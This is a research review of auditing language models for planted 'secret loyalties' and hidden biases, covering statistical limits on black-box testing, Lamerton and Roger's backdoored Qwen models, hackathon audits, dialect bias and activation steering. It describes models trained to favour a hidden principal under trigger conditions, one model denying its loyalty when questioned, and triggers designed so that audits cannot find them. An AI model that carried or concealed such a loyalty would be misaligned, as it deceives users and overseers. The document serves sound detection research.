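A recommendation for Marlo Cola is not unmistakable, since an honest assistant also makes it. The auditor has to compare two rates, and the number of answers needed from each model is approximately

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha}+z_{\beta})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two true rates. The value of $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 if the auditor accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference that does not exist, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 if the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

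When the assistant recommends Marlo Cola to people with guests 70% of the time and its base version does so 30% of the time, about 21 answers from each are enough to detect the difference. If the bias is weaker, and the assistant picks Marlo over a similar rival for a party 55% of the time while the base version does so 50% of the time, the auditor needs about 1,560 answers from each.

Because the formula squares the gap, a small difference in averages takes many more prompts to detect than a rare but obvious biased answer. In the earlier example, one cola question in twenty mentioned guests, which diluted a 40-point gap to 2 points (32% against 30%). Detecting that difference takes about 8,400 answers per model, 400 times as many as the guest questions alone would need. If only one question in 1,000 mentioned guests, it would take about 20 million. An auditor should therefore group the questions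 by feature and compare the models within each group, rather than rely on one overall rate.

Using matched pairs can also reduce the number of prompts needed. Suppose an auditor changes only the brand's name between the two prompts in each pair and runs the model at temperature zero. If the model's choices differ in 15% of the pairs, 10% in one direction and 5% in the other, about 470 pairs are enough to detect the 5-point difference. This reduction disappears if the model's choices are so random that they would often differ even when the prompt stayed the same.

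All these figures assume the auditor already suspects one brand. An auditor who tests 50 brands, each at the 5% significance level, has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm even if the assistant has no bias. The usual correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 50 tests, the 55–50 comparison then needs about 3,400 answers from each model for each brand, or 340,000 in all.

### Searching through conditions and beneficiaries

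An auditor may know neither whom a model serves nor when. Lamerton and Roger suggest listing plausible activation conditions and plausible principals, auditing every combination, and comparing the results. With 30 conditions, 50 principals and 20 Petri audits for each combination, the search takes

$$30\times 50\times 20 = 30{,}000 \text{ audits}$$

One paper calls a brute-force search over even a moderately broad set of possibilities "computationally prohibitive". Whether 30,000 audits is prohibitive depends on who pays. The search would cost $30,000 at $1 per audit, or $300,000 at $10. A university group might not be able to afford that for every model, but a leading AI company could.

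Twenty audits per combination can separate a rate of 70% from one of 30%, but not rates that are much closer together. At the 5% level, testing 1,500 combinations would also produce about 75 false alarms, which the auditor would have to test again with fresh conversations. Running 50 more audits on each would add only fewer than 4,000 in total. The more serious problem is that the search finds nothing if the condition that triggers the bias is not among the 30.

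Running fewer audits per combination is risky. In an earlier version of their study, Lamerton and Roger used ten prompts per politician in their handwritten tests and could not tell the real principal from the others. In their later tests, where the auditor also knew the condition, the model gave loyal-looking answers 18% of the time for the real principal and 4% to 8% of the time for the alternatives. By the formula above, telling 18% from 6% takes about 110 answers per politician. Lamerton and Roger propose saving effort instead by ranking the suspects and removing near-duplicate conditions.

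### Srivastava's limits on black-box testing

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves that for some models, even a cleverer method could not avoid these numbers. The theorems concern a tester who wants to estimate a model's average loss in real use, where loss is a score from 0 to 1 for how bad an answer is. In the cola case, the tester could score every recommendation of Marlo Cola as 1 and any other answer as 0.

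| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the cola example |
|---|---|---|
| $m$ | Number of test prompts | 1,000 |
| $\varepsilon$ | Share of test prompts that meet the activation condition | 1 in 10,000 |
| $\delta$ | Share of prompts in real use that meet it | 1 in 10 |
| $\ell_0$ | Average loss when the condition is absent | 0.3 |
| $\ell_1$ | Average loss when the condition is present | 0.7 |
| $L$ | The gap between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ | 0.4 |

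In these theorems $\varepsilon$ counts every test prompt that meets the condition, whether or not the answer gives the bias away. A passive tester draws prompts at random from a fixed collection. For any method of estimation such a tester might use, there is a model on which the average error is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

The proof compares an honest model with a biased one that behaves identically unless the condition is present. With probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, none of the test prompts meets the condition. The tester then gets the same answers from either model and has to give the same estimate, although their true losses differ by $\delta L$. If each model is equally likely, the estimate is on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two losses at least half the time, and is then off by at least $\delta L/2$. The average error in this case is therefore at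 least $\delta L/4$, which gives the quarter in the formula.

In the cola example, the honest assistant has an average loss of 0.30 in real use and the biased one has 0.34. The bound is $0.01\times 0.905$, so the tester's average error is at least 0.9 percentage points, when the true difference between the assistants is 4 points. Whenever $m\varepsilon$ is at most 1/6, the bound is at least $5\delta L/24$, and sending a few more prompts hardly lowers it.

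An adaptive tester, such as Petri's auditor, chooses each prompt after reading the earlier answers and can follow up a hint. Srivastava's second theorem describes a condition that gives no hints. It consists of prompts scattered at random, with nothing in common, so that every new prompt has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of meeting it, however the tester chooses. The chance of a hit in $m$ prompts is then at most $m\varepsilon$, and the average error on the worst model is at least

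$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$$

This bound is much weaker than it looks, because it contains $\varepsilon$ where the passive bound has $\delta$. The $\varepsilon$ appears because a randomly scattered condition is on average as rare among customers' prompts as among the tester's. With the numbers above, the bound is about nine recommendations in a million. The theorem does not show that an adaptive tester would miss a condition that one customer in ten meets.

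Srivastava considers a bias triggered by a cryptographic code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Real inputs can all contain valid codes, even though no tester with realistic computing power can make one. This result depends on standard cryptographic assumptions that nobody has proved. It might apply to a loyalty activated by a signal from its principal, but not to a bias that any customer can trigger by mentioning a party.

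### What an informed auditor can change

Srivastava says explicitly that these are worst cases and do not show that ordinary trained models behave this way. A real activation condition usually has a meaning, so the prompts that trigger it tend to be related. For example, an adaptive auditor who gets an odd answer about birthdays can try barbecues and dinner parties next.

Real biases may also show occasionally when their condition is absent, although the first two theorems assume that a biased model is then indistinguishable from an unbiased one. Lamerton and Roger's main models gave loyal answers in 1.5% to 2.5% of conversations that involved the relevant politician but not the activation condition. Their judge tended to raise false alarms, so the true rates may be lower. But at 2.5%, an auditor would need only about 120 such conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a loyal answer.

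An auditor can help most by raising $\varepsilon$. The passive bound is high because guests come up in only one test prompt in 10,000, compared with one real prompt in ten. If the auditor takes 1,000 prompts from the supermarket's customer logs, about 100 will involve guests, and the bound falls practically to zero. A tip about parties would work as well, because the auditor could then mention guests in every prompt. Neither approach requires access to the model's weights, although the logs are a form of outside-the-box access.

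This bears on Srivastava's last theorem, which seems to show that white-box access gets round the problem. The tester has a probe, a classifier that reads the model's activations and reports whether the condition is present. Its quality $\gamma$ is the share of present cases it recognises plus the share of absent cases it recognises, minus 1, so a perfect probe scores 1 and a useless one 0. To estimate the average loss to within $t$, with a risk $\eta$ of failing, the theorem gives as sufficient

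$$m \ge \frac{18}{\gamma^2 t^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

samples from real use, and as many from tests. Nothing in this formula depends on how rare the condition is in testing. But the tester has received two things the black-box tester did not have: a working probe and samples from real use. The samples alone would solve the problem. A black-box tester could put them to the model, score the answers and take the average. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, this takes $\ln(2/\eta)/(2t^2)$ samples. For an error of at most 5 points with 95% confidence, that is about 740, while the white-box formula gives about 39,500 even with a perfect probe.

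Both numbers are sufficient, but smaller ones might be too, so the comparison does not show that probes are useless. A probe could be valuable when a judge cannot recognise a harmful answer by reading it. The white-box proof also has a gap. The formulas that correct for the probe's mistakes leave out weights that the proof uses, so the stated number of samples may not be enough.

### Is the list of suspects short enough?

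Several writers on secret loyalties think the search is manageable because there are few plausible principals. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls this a "tractable defensive foothold". According to *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer*, an auditor can check whether a model is loyal to each name on a list instead of searching for any hidden goal. The auditor could pose as each suspect in turn, ask for the same improper favour and compare how often the model agrees. With grey-box access, the auditor could give the model an unfinished sentence about whom it serves and read the probability of each name directly, without sampling thousands of answers.

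But the number of audits depends on the length of the list. At 30 conditions per principal and 20 audits per condition, the 25 high-priority principals mentioned earlier would take 15,000 audits, and the longer list of up to 2,000 would take as many as 1.2 million.

Knowing the principal can also shorten the list of conditions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a thorough evaluation would test principals in scenarios where their interests are at stake. Marlo's maker gains most when people buy in bulk, so an auditor who suspected the company might think fairly quickly to test prompts about parties. But in Lamerton and Roger's trial, auditors who knew the principal still missed the loyalty in most attempts. A competent attacker would also have trained the model against the obvious tests, and *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer* concedes that this applies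 to the tests it suggests.

A second argument, made in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, is that defenders need to catch each principal only once. If an audit has a 20% chance of finding a loyalty, and the same principal plants one in each of five successive models, the chance that at least one audit succeeds is $1-0.8^5$, or 67%. This calculation assumes the audits are independent. If they all use the same prompts and the attacker always chooses a condition those prompts miss, five audits are no better than one. Even if a later audit succeeds, the principal could already have got what they wanted from an earlier model.

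The same essay argues that different companies' models are unlikely to share loyalties, so auditors can compare the models with each other. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) present a black-box method for this in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*. They put the same questions to a suspect model and to models from other developers. A separate program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and they measure how far the suspect model's answers are from the others on average. They then test whether the distance is larger than chance would explain. As a second check, a judge model scores each answer for features such as evasiveness.

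One audit used 100 questions on topics sensitive for China and collected 800 answers from eight systems. Two of the systems ran the same Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, one on its maker's website and the other on Amazon's servers. An auditor can compare the answers from such a pair to separate what the model learned in training from what the website adds.

The method needs no base version and no agreed standard of neutrality, which makes it useful to outsiders. It does not show why a model differs from the others, and it would miss a bias that all the models share, perhaps from learning on similar data. The auditor also has to choose the topic in advance, so if none of the questions mentions guests, the supermarket's assistant will look like all the others.

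## What happened when auditors tested models with a planted loyalty?

A list of suspects helps only if testing the right name gives a different result from testing the others. Lamerton and Roger checked this in May 2026 by auditing their own loyal models, simulating auditors with different amounts of prior knowledge. The models were versions of Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. They encouraged users to take extreme action on behalf of one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views and wanted to help that politician. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

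### A narrow loyalty in numbers

Before auditing the models, Lamerton and Roger checked how reliably the loyalty appeared and how well it stayed within its limits. They used conversations that resembled the training examples but were not in the training data.

| Measure | What it means | Result for the three main models |
|---|---|---|
| Activation rate | Loyal answers when the user is extreme and supports the right politician | About 70% |
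| Activation selectivity | Normal answers when the politician is right but the activation condition is absent | 97.5% to 98.5% |
| Principal selectivity | Normal answers when an extreme user supports a different politician | 99% to 100% |
| KL divergence | Difference from the base version's word predictions in ordinary chats | 0.002 to 0.004 |

The activation rate is 70%, so an auditor who found the right kind of conversation would see the loyalty within three tries 97% of the time. The two selectivity measures show why an auditor is unlikely to find that kind of conversation by luck. An auditor who talks about the right politician in ordinary ways will see a loyal answer about once in fifty conversations, and one who plays an extremist supporting the wrong politician will see practically none. Because the divergence is low, reading the model's everyday chats won't help either.

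Lamerton and Roger also made a fourth model with 7 billion weights, whose loyalty was less tightly confined. It gave loyal-looking answers in 39% of conversations with extreme users who opposed the politician and in 19% of those with extreme users who supported somebody else, although the second figure may be nearer 13% because the judge model made mistakes. These misfires were more common for politicians who resembled the principal. They occurred in 9 of 17 conversations for one such politician and in 0 of 11 for the least similar. The samples are tiny, but an auditor who noticed this pattern could use it to help identify the principal.

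### Five levels of knowledge

The auditor had one of five levels of knowledge. Levels 3 and 4 are alternatives, since an auditor at level 4 knows the politician but not the activation condition.

| Level | What the auditor knew | What this would be in the cola case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | The assistant may have some hidden aim |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | The assistant may secretly favour someone |
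| 3 | Level 2, plus the activation condition | It favours someone when customers expect guests |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the principal | It favours Marlo's maker in some situation |
| 5 | Both the condition and the principal | It pushes Marlo Cola when customers expect guests |

At level 5, the auditor already knows everything the audit is meant to discover. Lamerton and Roger included this level as an upper bound on how well the techniques work.

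### The handwritten prompts

Lamerton and Roger's five techniques were direct questions, answer prefills, scratchpad prefills, raw text completion, and letting the model write both sides of the conversation. Each model gave 30 answers per technique at each level, for a total of 150 per level. The table shows the share of these answers that revealed the loyalty.

| Model | Levels 1 to 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
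|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 7 billion weights | 0% | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| 7 billion weights, less confined | 0% | 5.3% | 6.7% |
| 32 billion weights | 0% | 6.0% | 16.7% |
| Untouched Qwen models | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At level 4, the most successful single technique was asking the 7-billion-weight model directly, which worked 5 times out of 30 (17%). At level 5, asking the largest model directly worked 10 times out of 30. The untouched models never produced a confirmed answer, so a real auditor who got one would have good reason to take it seriously.

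One success at level 4 shows how a technique can supply knowledge that the auditor lacks, in this case the activation condition. The auditor named the politician and asked the largest model what activated its loyalty. The model offered to help, then wrote the next user message itself, in the voice of a user who met the condition. The message requested concrete plans, and the model answered it as it had learned to.

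At level 4, the two kinds of prefill succeeded in only 1 of 240 answers from the four loyal models. These models may not have been able to describe their loyalty. They had learned to act on it in certain conversations, and a model can learn that without being able to describe its own behaviour. If so, the zeros at levels 1 and 2 are partly because the models could not give the description they were asked for.

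Lamerton and Roger's strict scoring kept invented confessions out of the results, but it would also have excluded useful leads. If a model had named the right politician but the wrong condition, they would have recorded a miss, even though a working auditor would have used the answer to go from level 2 to level 4 and start a new round of tests.

The published counts are also inconsistent. The percentages for all the audited models, including three more described below, correspond to a total of 103 confirmed answers, but Lamerton and Roger report confirming only 71 of the 106 that the judge flagged. The rates at levels 4 and 5 may therefore be too high, but the zeros at levels 1 to 3 are unaffected.

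### The automated audits

An auditor using fixed prompts cannot follow up on a hint, so Lamerton and Roger also used Petri for 20 conversations with each model at each level. They put what the auditor knew at that level into Petri's instructions. Then they compared loyal and untouched models on four scores from Petri's judge: how concerning the conversation is, whether it needs attention, and how far the model cooperates with misuse or terrorism.

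The loyal models scored about the same as the untouched ones up to level 4, and clearly higher only at level 5. In an earlier version of the study, Lamerton and Roger found that the untouched models scored at least as high as the loyal ones at levels 1 and 2. Petri found something worrying in nearly every model it was instructed to treat as suspect.

These four scores are poorly suited to detecting a planted loyalty, because they measure how alarming a conversation is, not whom the model favours. A model that helps any extremist gets the same score as one that helps only the supporters of one politician. Petri did better on Talaei and colleagues' owl and Fanta models, with scoring written for hidden preferences, but those models were much easier targets. Even so, if the judge had recorded which politician each conversation favoured, the results might have shown a pattern that an average score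 for "concerning" behaviour hides.

### Why the activation condition was not enough

At level 3, the auditor knew what kind of user activates the loyalty but still found nothing, because the condition depends on who the principal is. The user has to be an extremist who wants to help a particular politician, and the auditor had to guess which one.

Suppose Petri picks a politician at random from a list of 50 for each of its 20 conversations, and the loyalty appears half the time when the name is right. The chance of seeing it even once is

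$$1-(1-0.02\times 0.5)^{20}\approx 18\%$$

A single hit would also be easy to overlook, because one extreme conversation out of 20 raises the average score by less than half a point on a scale from 1 to 10.

The cola bias would be far easier to find at level 3. An auditor who knew about the guests, but not the brand, could ask what to serve them and count the brands in the answers. The shopping assistant mentions Marlo Cola without being asked about it, whereas Lamerton and Roger's models showed their loyalty only after the user brought up the politician. Their level 3 result therefore applies to loyalties that need the principal's name in the conversation, and is little evidence about biases that lead the model to introduce the name.

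Level 4 has the opposite problem. The auditor can mention the politician in every conversation but must also happen to present a user with extreme views, and ordinary questions about politics won't do that.

### Swapping in other politicians

Lamerton and Roger tested whether the 7-billion-weight model would encourage political violence for anyone or specifically for the politician it was trained to favor. They gave Petri full details of the loyalty, then replaced the politician's name with four others, one at a time, and ran 20 conversations for each name. The original name drew higher scores than the alternatives on three of the four measures, which is good evidence that the loyalty had a specific target.

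The handwritten prompts pointed the same way, though less firmly, because the error ranges for the real principal and the others overlap.

The same swap failed at level 4 because, without the activation condition, Petri triggered the loyalty too rarely for any name to stand out. The comparison can confirm a nearly complete suspicion, but an auditor with only a list of names would also have to search through possible conditions.

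### How much of the failure belongs to the audits?

Each sample had only 30 answers from ten prompts, so even the best result at level 4 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 34%. The zeros at levels 1 to 3 are more convincing when combined, because the three main models gave 1,350 answers at those levels without one success. If the techniques had worked even 1% of the time, the auditors would probably have had about 13 successes. But those answers came from only 150 different prompts, all written by the same few people, so they are weak evidence about what a more inventive auditor could have done.

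The ranking of the techniques is even less reliable. In the earlier version of the study, which used ten answers per test, direct questions failed at all of the first four levels. In the later version, direct questions produced more confirmed answers at level 4 than any other technique.

Untouched models made the Petri audits harder to interpret. When Lamerton and Roger read the level 5 conversations themselves, they found loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of those with the smallest untouched model and 40% of those with its loyal counterpart, so an auditor relying on these rates would have accused the wrong model. In one conversation, the untouched model first advised against violence, then gave in when Petri wrote that its ideas were too slow. Such behaviour in untouched models makes a loyalty to one politician hard to detect. Lamerton and Roger found the loyalty easier to attribute in the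 largest model, whose answers were more clearly tied to the politician.

Another weakness is that the planted loyalty appeared less often in the audits than in conversations that resembled the training examples. For the three main models, the rate was about 70% in those conversations but 40% to 50% with Petri at level 5, where the auditor knew everything. Lamerton and Roger also trained three models on mostly ordinary data with a small share of loyalty examples. These models gave loyal answers in 56% to 65% of conversations that resembled the training examples, but in 3 of 60 with Petri at level 5.

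An audit cannot find behaviour that a model doesn't show. If the loyalty failed to activate for the extremists Petri simulated, it would probably also have failed for many real ones, who would phrase things in their own way. In that case, some of the audits that missed the loyalty were accurately describing a model less dangerous than its makers intended. Lamerton and Roger suggest three causes: the models may be too small to generalise, the artificial training conversations may have been too poor, and the training that confined the loyalty may also have weakened it. They warn that an attacker with more resources could do better.

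It is unclear whether a more robust loyalty would also be harder to detect. It would activate in more of an auditor's conversations, so Petri would have more chances to detect it. The handwritten prompts also exposed the largest of the four loyal models most often at levels 4 and 5, and Lamerton and Roger think greater capability might make a loyalty harder to hide. At level 4, though, the largest model gave only two more revealing answers than the smallest, 9 compared with 7.

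Qwen-2.5 dates from 2024, and even its 32-billion-weight version is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The results may not apply to those models, or to loyalties that arise in other ways. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that how easily researchers can read a hidden behaviour from a model's internals depends strongly on how they trained the model. Lamerton and Roger's models suggest that training also affects how easily black-box methods can detect such behaviour. With the same principal and the same auditor at level 5, Petri brought out the loyalty in 70% of conversations with the less confined model, but in no conversations with two of the three diluted models.

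### What later audits add

The post *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* is the closest thing to a replication. It repeated the five handwritten techniques on Lamerton and Roger's smallest model and detected the loyalty in 0% of answers at levels 1 to 3, 10% at level 4 and 17% at level 5. The pattern is the same as in the original, with somewhat higher rates once the auditor knew the principal.

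They also found the model much less selective than Lamerton and Roger had. It behaved normally in 74% of conversations about the wrong politician and 79% of those without extreme intent, compared with nearly 100% in the original tests. They attributed the differences to their own test conversations and prompts. If their figures are right, the loyalty affected about a quarter of the conversations that narrowly failed to meet its conditions, yet the handwritten techniques still missed it at the first three levels. That would suggest the techniques were weak more than that the loyalty was well hidden, since an auditor who role-played extreme supporters of various politicians should have noticed something.

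The replication also has limits. An AI judge scored almost everything, which the researchers consider probably the weakest part of their work. They did not run the full set of audits, and they tested one small model with one principal. Some of their level 5 prompts had the model begin its answer by admitting the loyalty, which makes it hard to tell whether the rest of the answer revealed the loyalty or was just a plausible continuation.

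In July 2026, Apart Research held a weekend hackathon on secret loyalties, where participants could audit models released for the purpose. One was a fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion weights. In its public description, *sl-organism-a-7b*, Alamerton writes only that the model "may contain" a covert behaviour and leaves auditors to work out the rest. The description doesn't identify this model as the 7-billion-weight model from the study.

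One participant audited the model in three stages. The participant first asked it directly about hidden loyalties, and it denied having any. The participant then put it in business and policy situations where serving a hidden principal would mean giving bad advice. The model played down security flaws in fictional software and advised against making them public. Finally, the participant gave it business and legal scenarios that differed only in the organisation's name. The model recommended strict scrutiny for the control company, but made excuses for the target company's market power and suggested public relations strategies for it.

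The matched pairs in the third stage are a sound design, but the result is only a lead. The participant described the double standard without saying how often it occurred, and did not report running the same scenarios on an untouched Qwen model, which might also treat two companies differently. Nobody has confirmed that the company is the model's principal. If the model is the one loyal to a politician, its apparent bias towards a company is a false alarm.

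For another hackathon project, *LoyalLens*, 2vane trained new models with fictional principals. *LoyalLens* nevertheless compares its perfect white-box score with Lamerton and Roger's 0% and describes the two as tests of the same threat on the same model. Its method also needs a control model trained on almost identical data without the loyalty, which an auditor of a real product would not have.

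Later writers have tended to omit the original result's qualifications. According to Forethought's research agenda, black-box auditing failed to distinguish the loyal models from untouched ones. That is accurate for auditors without a good tip, but Petri did distinguish the larger loyal models when given both the politician and the condition. Lamerton and Roger conclude that auditors will probably also need white-box methods and checks of the training data. Their data check found some of the planted examples, but they did not try any white-box method on these models.

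Much of this work has yet to be done. MATS, a research training programme, invites applicants to work with Alfie Lamerton and Joe Kwon on its page *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*. The projects they want to pursue on models with secret loyalties include black-box audits, white-box audits and audits by AI agents.

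## Can a model that treats matched cases alike still be biased?

Lamerton and Roger's auditors usually failed because they did not know which politician the model favoured. An auditor who suspects racial or gender bias knows which groups to compare, and can send the model matched pairs that differ only in the applicant's group. The model passes if it treats both versions of every case alike. Two studies from 2026 looked inside models that had passed or nearly passed such tests, and found internal differences between groups that could still change the models' decisions.

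### From job applications to language models

Economists used this method on employers long before anyone used it on language models. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. They picked distinctively White and African-American names from birth records and dropped any that people in a street survey did not connect with the intended race. They then assigned the names to the résumés at random, so only the names could explain a gap in callbacks. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with African-American-sounding names.

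Each employer usually received four different résumés, so the comparison worked only on average. With a language model, an auditor can submit the same application twice and change nothing but the name, since the model doesn't remember the first version. For $n$ pairs, let $y_i^A$ be 1 if the model approves application $i$ with a name from group A and 0 if it refuses, and define $y_i^B$ in the same way. The gap between the groups is

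$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i^A-y_i^B\right)$$

Suppose the supermarket also uses a language model to decide who gets a store credit card, and an auditor sends it 200 pairs. The model approves both versions in 90 pairs and refuses both in 80. It approves only the group A version in 20 pairs and only the group B version in 10. The gap in approval rates is $(20-10)/200$, or 5 percentage points.

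Only the 30 pairs with different answers affect this result. The standard check, McNemar's test, compares their split with what coin tosses would produce. Thirty tosses split 20 to 10 or more unevenly about 10% of the time, so this is weak evidence of bias. The auditor should also report how many pairs disagreed. If the model had approved only A in 60 pairs and only B in another 60, the gap in approval rates would be zero even though the name had changed the outcome in more than half the cases.

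This test requires no theory of how the model works, and it measures the outcome applicants care about, whether they get the card. But the result can depend on the task. When Lukk had 14 models rate appeals for money one at a time, they gave slightly higher ratings to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to White ones, but the same models put Asian applicants slightly below White ones when ranking appeals against each other.

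### What a name leaves out

Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that some employers might not have noticed the names or connected them with race. A model can also fail to infer race from a name. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.2 could infer users' race from their prompts. It identified 99% of users as Black when the prompt said they were, but only 9% to 36% when the sole clue was a distinctively Black first name.

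A model can also react to a proxy, a feature that tends to go with group membership. Applicants for the store card might have to write a few sentences about themselves, and some would write in a dialect. An auditor who changes only the names leaves those sentences the same in both versions, so the audit cannot detect a model that marks people down for dialect.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested models up to GPT-4 for covert bias. They used texts in African American English and in standard American English, many of them pairs with the same meaning, and never mentioned race. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the others. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty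 for 27.7% of the speakers of African American English and 22.8% of the others. Yet when the researchers asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives. Training on human feedback appeared to have improved what the models said about race without changing their associations with the dialect.

Newer models have the same problem. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama-3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT model rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated African American English less favourably, and the difference grew when both versions of a tweet appeared in one prompt. Side-by-side comparison had the opposite effect in Lukk's study, where models split the money equally between appeals that were identical except for the names. Models may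 have learned to treat people equally in familiar comparisons, such as between names, but not when the dialect differs.

Researchers have found similar associations in other languages. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports bias in the traits that models assign and in the decisions they make. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), models linked Straattaal, a multi-ethnic variety of Dutch, with people from a migration background. Larger commercial models generally made the link more strongly. One possible cause is that training data contains little dialect. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets, partly because quality filters remove it.

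Most of these experiments are themselves matched-pair tests that vary dialect instead of the name. The method can therefore detect bias that works through a proxy if the pairs vary that proxy, but choosing the right pairs is difficult. Tonneau and colleagues sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice, and signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two of these cues produced clear gaps in opposite directions. Names usually produced almost no gap, while dialect often produced one. In 32% of cases, an auditor who relied on one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about which race the model favoured.

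However, dialect changes the grammar and reading level of a request as well as the apparent race of its writer. One of the three models, OLMo 2, never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps, so it was probably reacting to the language itself. An applicant who loses a loan this way is harmed just as much, but the developer would need a different remedy.

### Changing the signal inside the model

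Nobody can write a matched pair for every proxy. With white-box access, an auditor can instead change how strongly the model's activations represent a group, and see whether its decisions change. Researchers call this steering, and also use it, for example, to get a model to disclose a hidden behaviour.

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and each layer produces a long list of activations. To find a direction for race, the auditor runs $N$ matched pairs through the model and records the activations at one layer. If $h_i^B$ and $h_i^W$ are the activations for the versions with a Black-associated and a White-associated name, the steering vector is their average difference:

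$$\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^B-h_i^W\right)$$

The auditor then takes a new application with activations $h$ and replaces them with

$$\tilde h=h+\alpha\mu$$

The remaining layers run as usual and produce a decision. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the activations towards their average for Black-associated names, and a negative one pushes them towards their average for White-associated names. If a layer had only two activations, averaging (5, 2) for Black-associated names and (4, 2) for White-associated names, the vector would be (1, 0). Steering with $\alpha = 10$ would add 10 to the first activation, ten times the average difference between the groups.

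### The mortgage experiment

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) used this method on mortgage decisions. The two Bank of England researchers wrote 1,500 pairs of applications. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but the applicants' names were associated with different races. The researchers asked Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, to approve or deny each application.

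The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 in one direction and 10 in the other, about as even a split as chance would produce. By the usual formula for paired data, a true gap of more than about 0.75 percentage points would be hard to reconcile with this result. The model's confidence in its decisions did not differ noticeably either. The model convincingly passed this test of names on a standard form.

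Inside the model, the average difference between the two versions of an application grew from near 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. In a sample of 100 pairs, the model had approved 32 applications with White-associated names. Tripathy and Buckmann steered the model's activations for these 32 towards the average for Black-associated names. At the highest strength, 40, steering in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all of the approvals into denials. Steering in early or late layers had little effect.

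Tripathy and Buckmann describe the effect as asymmetric because pushing denied applications with Black-associated names the other way rarely led to an approval. But this compares turning approvals into denials with turning denials into approvals, and a model that denies nearly three-quarters of applications may be easier to push towards denial, whatever the push represents. A fairer comparison would push approved applications with Black-associated names towards the White average. They included this test but described it in the same words as a different one, so the asymmetry is less certain than they suggest.

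The results also varied between models. Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B both passed the matched-pair test too. Steering Qwen2.5-14B worked best on applications with Black-associated names and in later layers. Steering Llama-3.1-8B did not reliably reverse decisions. In the layers where steering had an effect, Llama-3.1-8B often stopped giving a clear answer, with the two permitted answers together receiving less than half of the probability.

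### Does steering create the effect it measures?

The trouble with Llama illustrates the main objection to these experiments, which is that strong steering may push a model into states that no real application would produce. Its behaviour in those states may reveal little about its behaviour in use. In Gemma, the steering vector was about 1% as large as the activations it was added to. At strength 40, the added vector was therefore about 40% as large as the activations, and forty times as large as the average difference that the names had made to them.

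Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common ways of editing activations, including those that use average differences, often take a model outside its natural range. In their geometric example, a model's natural states fill a circle of radius $r$. If a researcher combines the horizontal position of the rightmost point with the vertical position of the topmost, the result lies $r\sqrt2$ from the centre, outside the circle. This is harmless if the later layers ignore the difference, but it can activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues conclude that a change in behaviour is not enough to show how the model normally works, but they do not conclude that such experiments are wrong.

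Tripathy and Buckmann offer a placebo test as evidence that the vector carries a real signal about race. They built vectors from pairs of names associated with the same race, and these reversed far fewer decisions. However, the placebo vectors were also much shorter, so they pushed the model less at the same nominal strength. A vector of equal length pointing in an unrelated direction would have been a stricter control.

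They also took the vector from layer 46 and inserted it at layer 24, where it reversed every approval at strength 10. They conclude that the late layers still carry information relevant to the decision, but that the model has learned to disregard it there. However, the late vector is much longer than the one from layer 24, and they do not describe shortening it, so strength 10 was a larger push than it would have been with the layer 24 vector. The two tests make it less likely, but still possible, that any disturbance would have had the same effect.

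Newer methods are designed to avoid the problem. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a way to move activations along the curved region they naturally occupy instead of along a straight line. A simpler precaution is to push the activations only slightly.

### A sensitivity score for four kinds of decision

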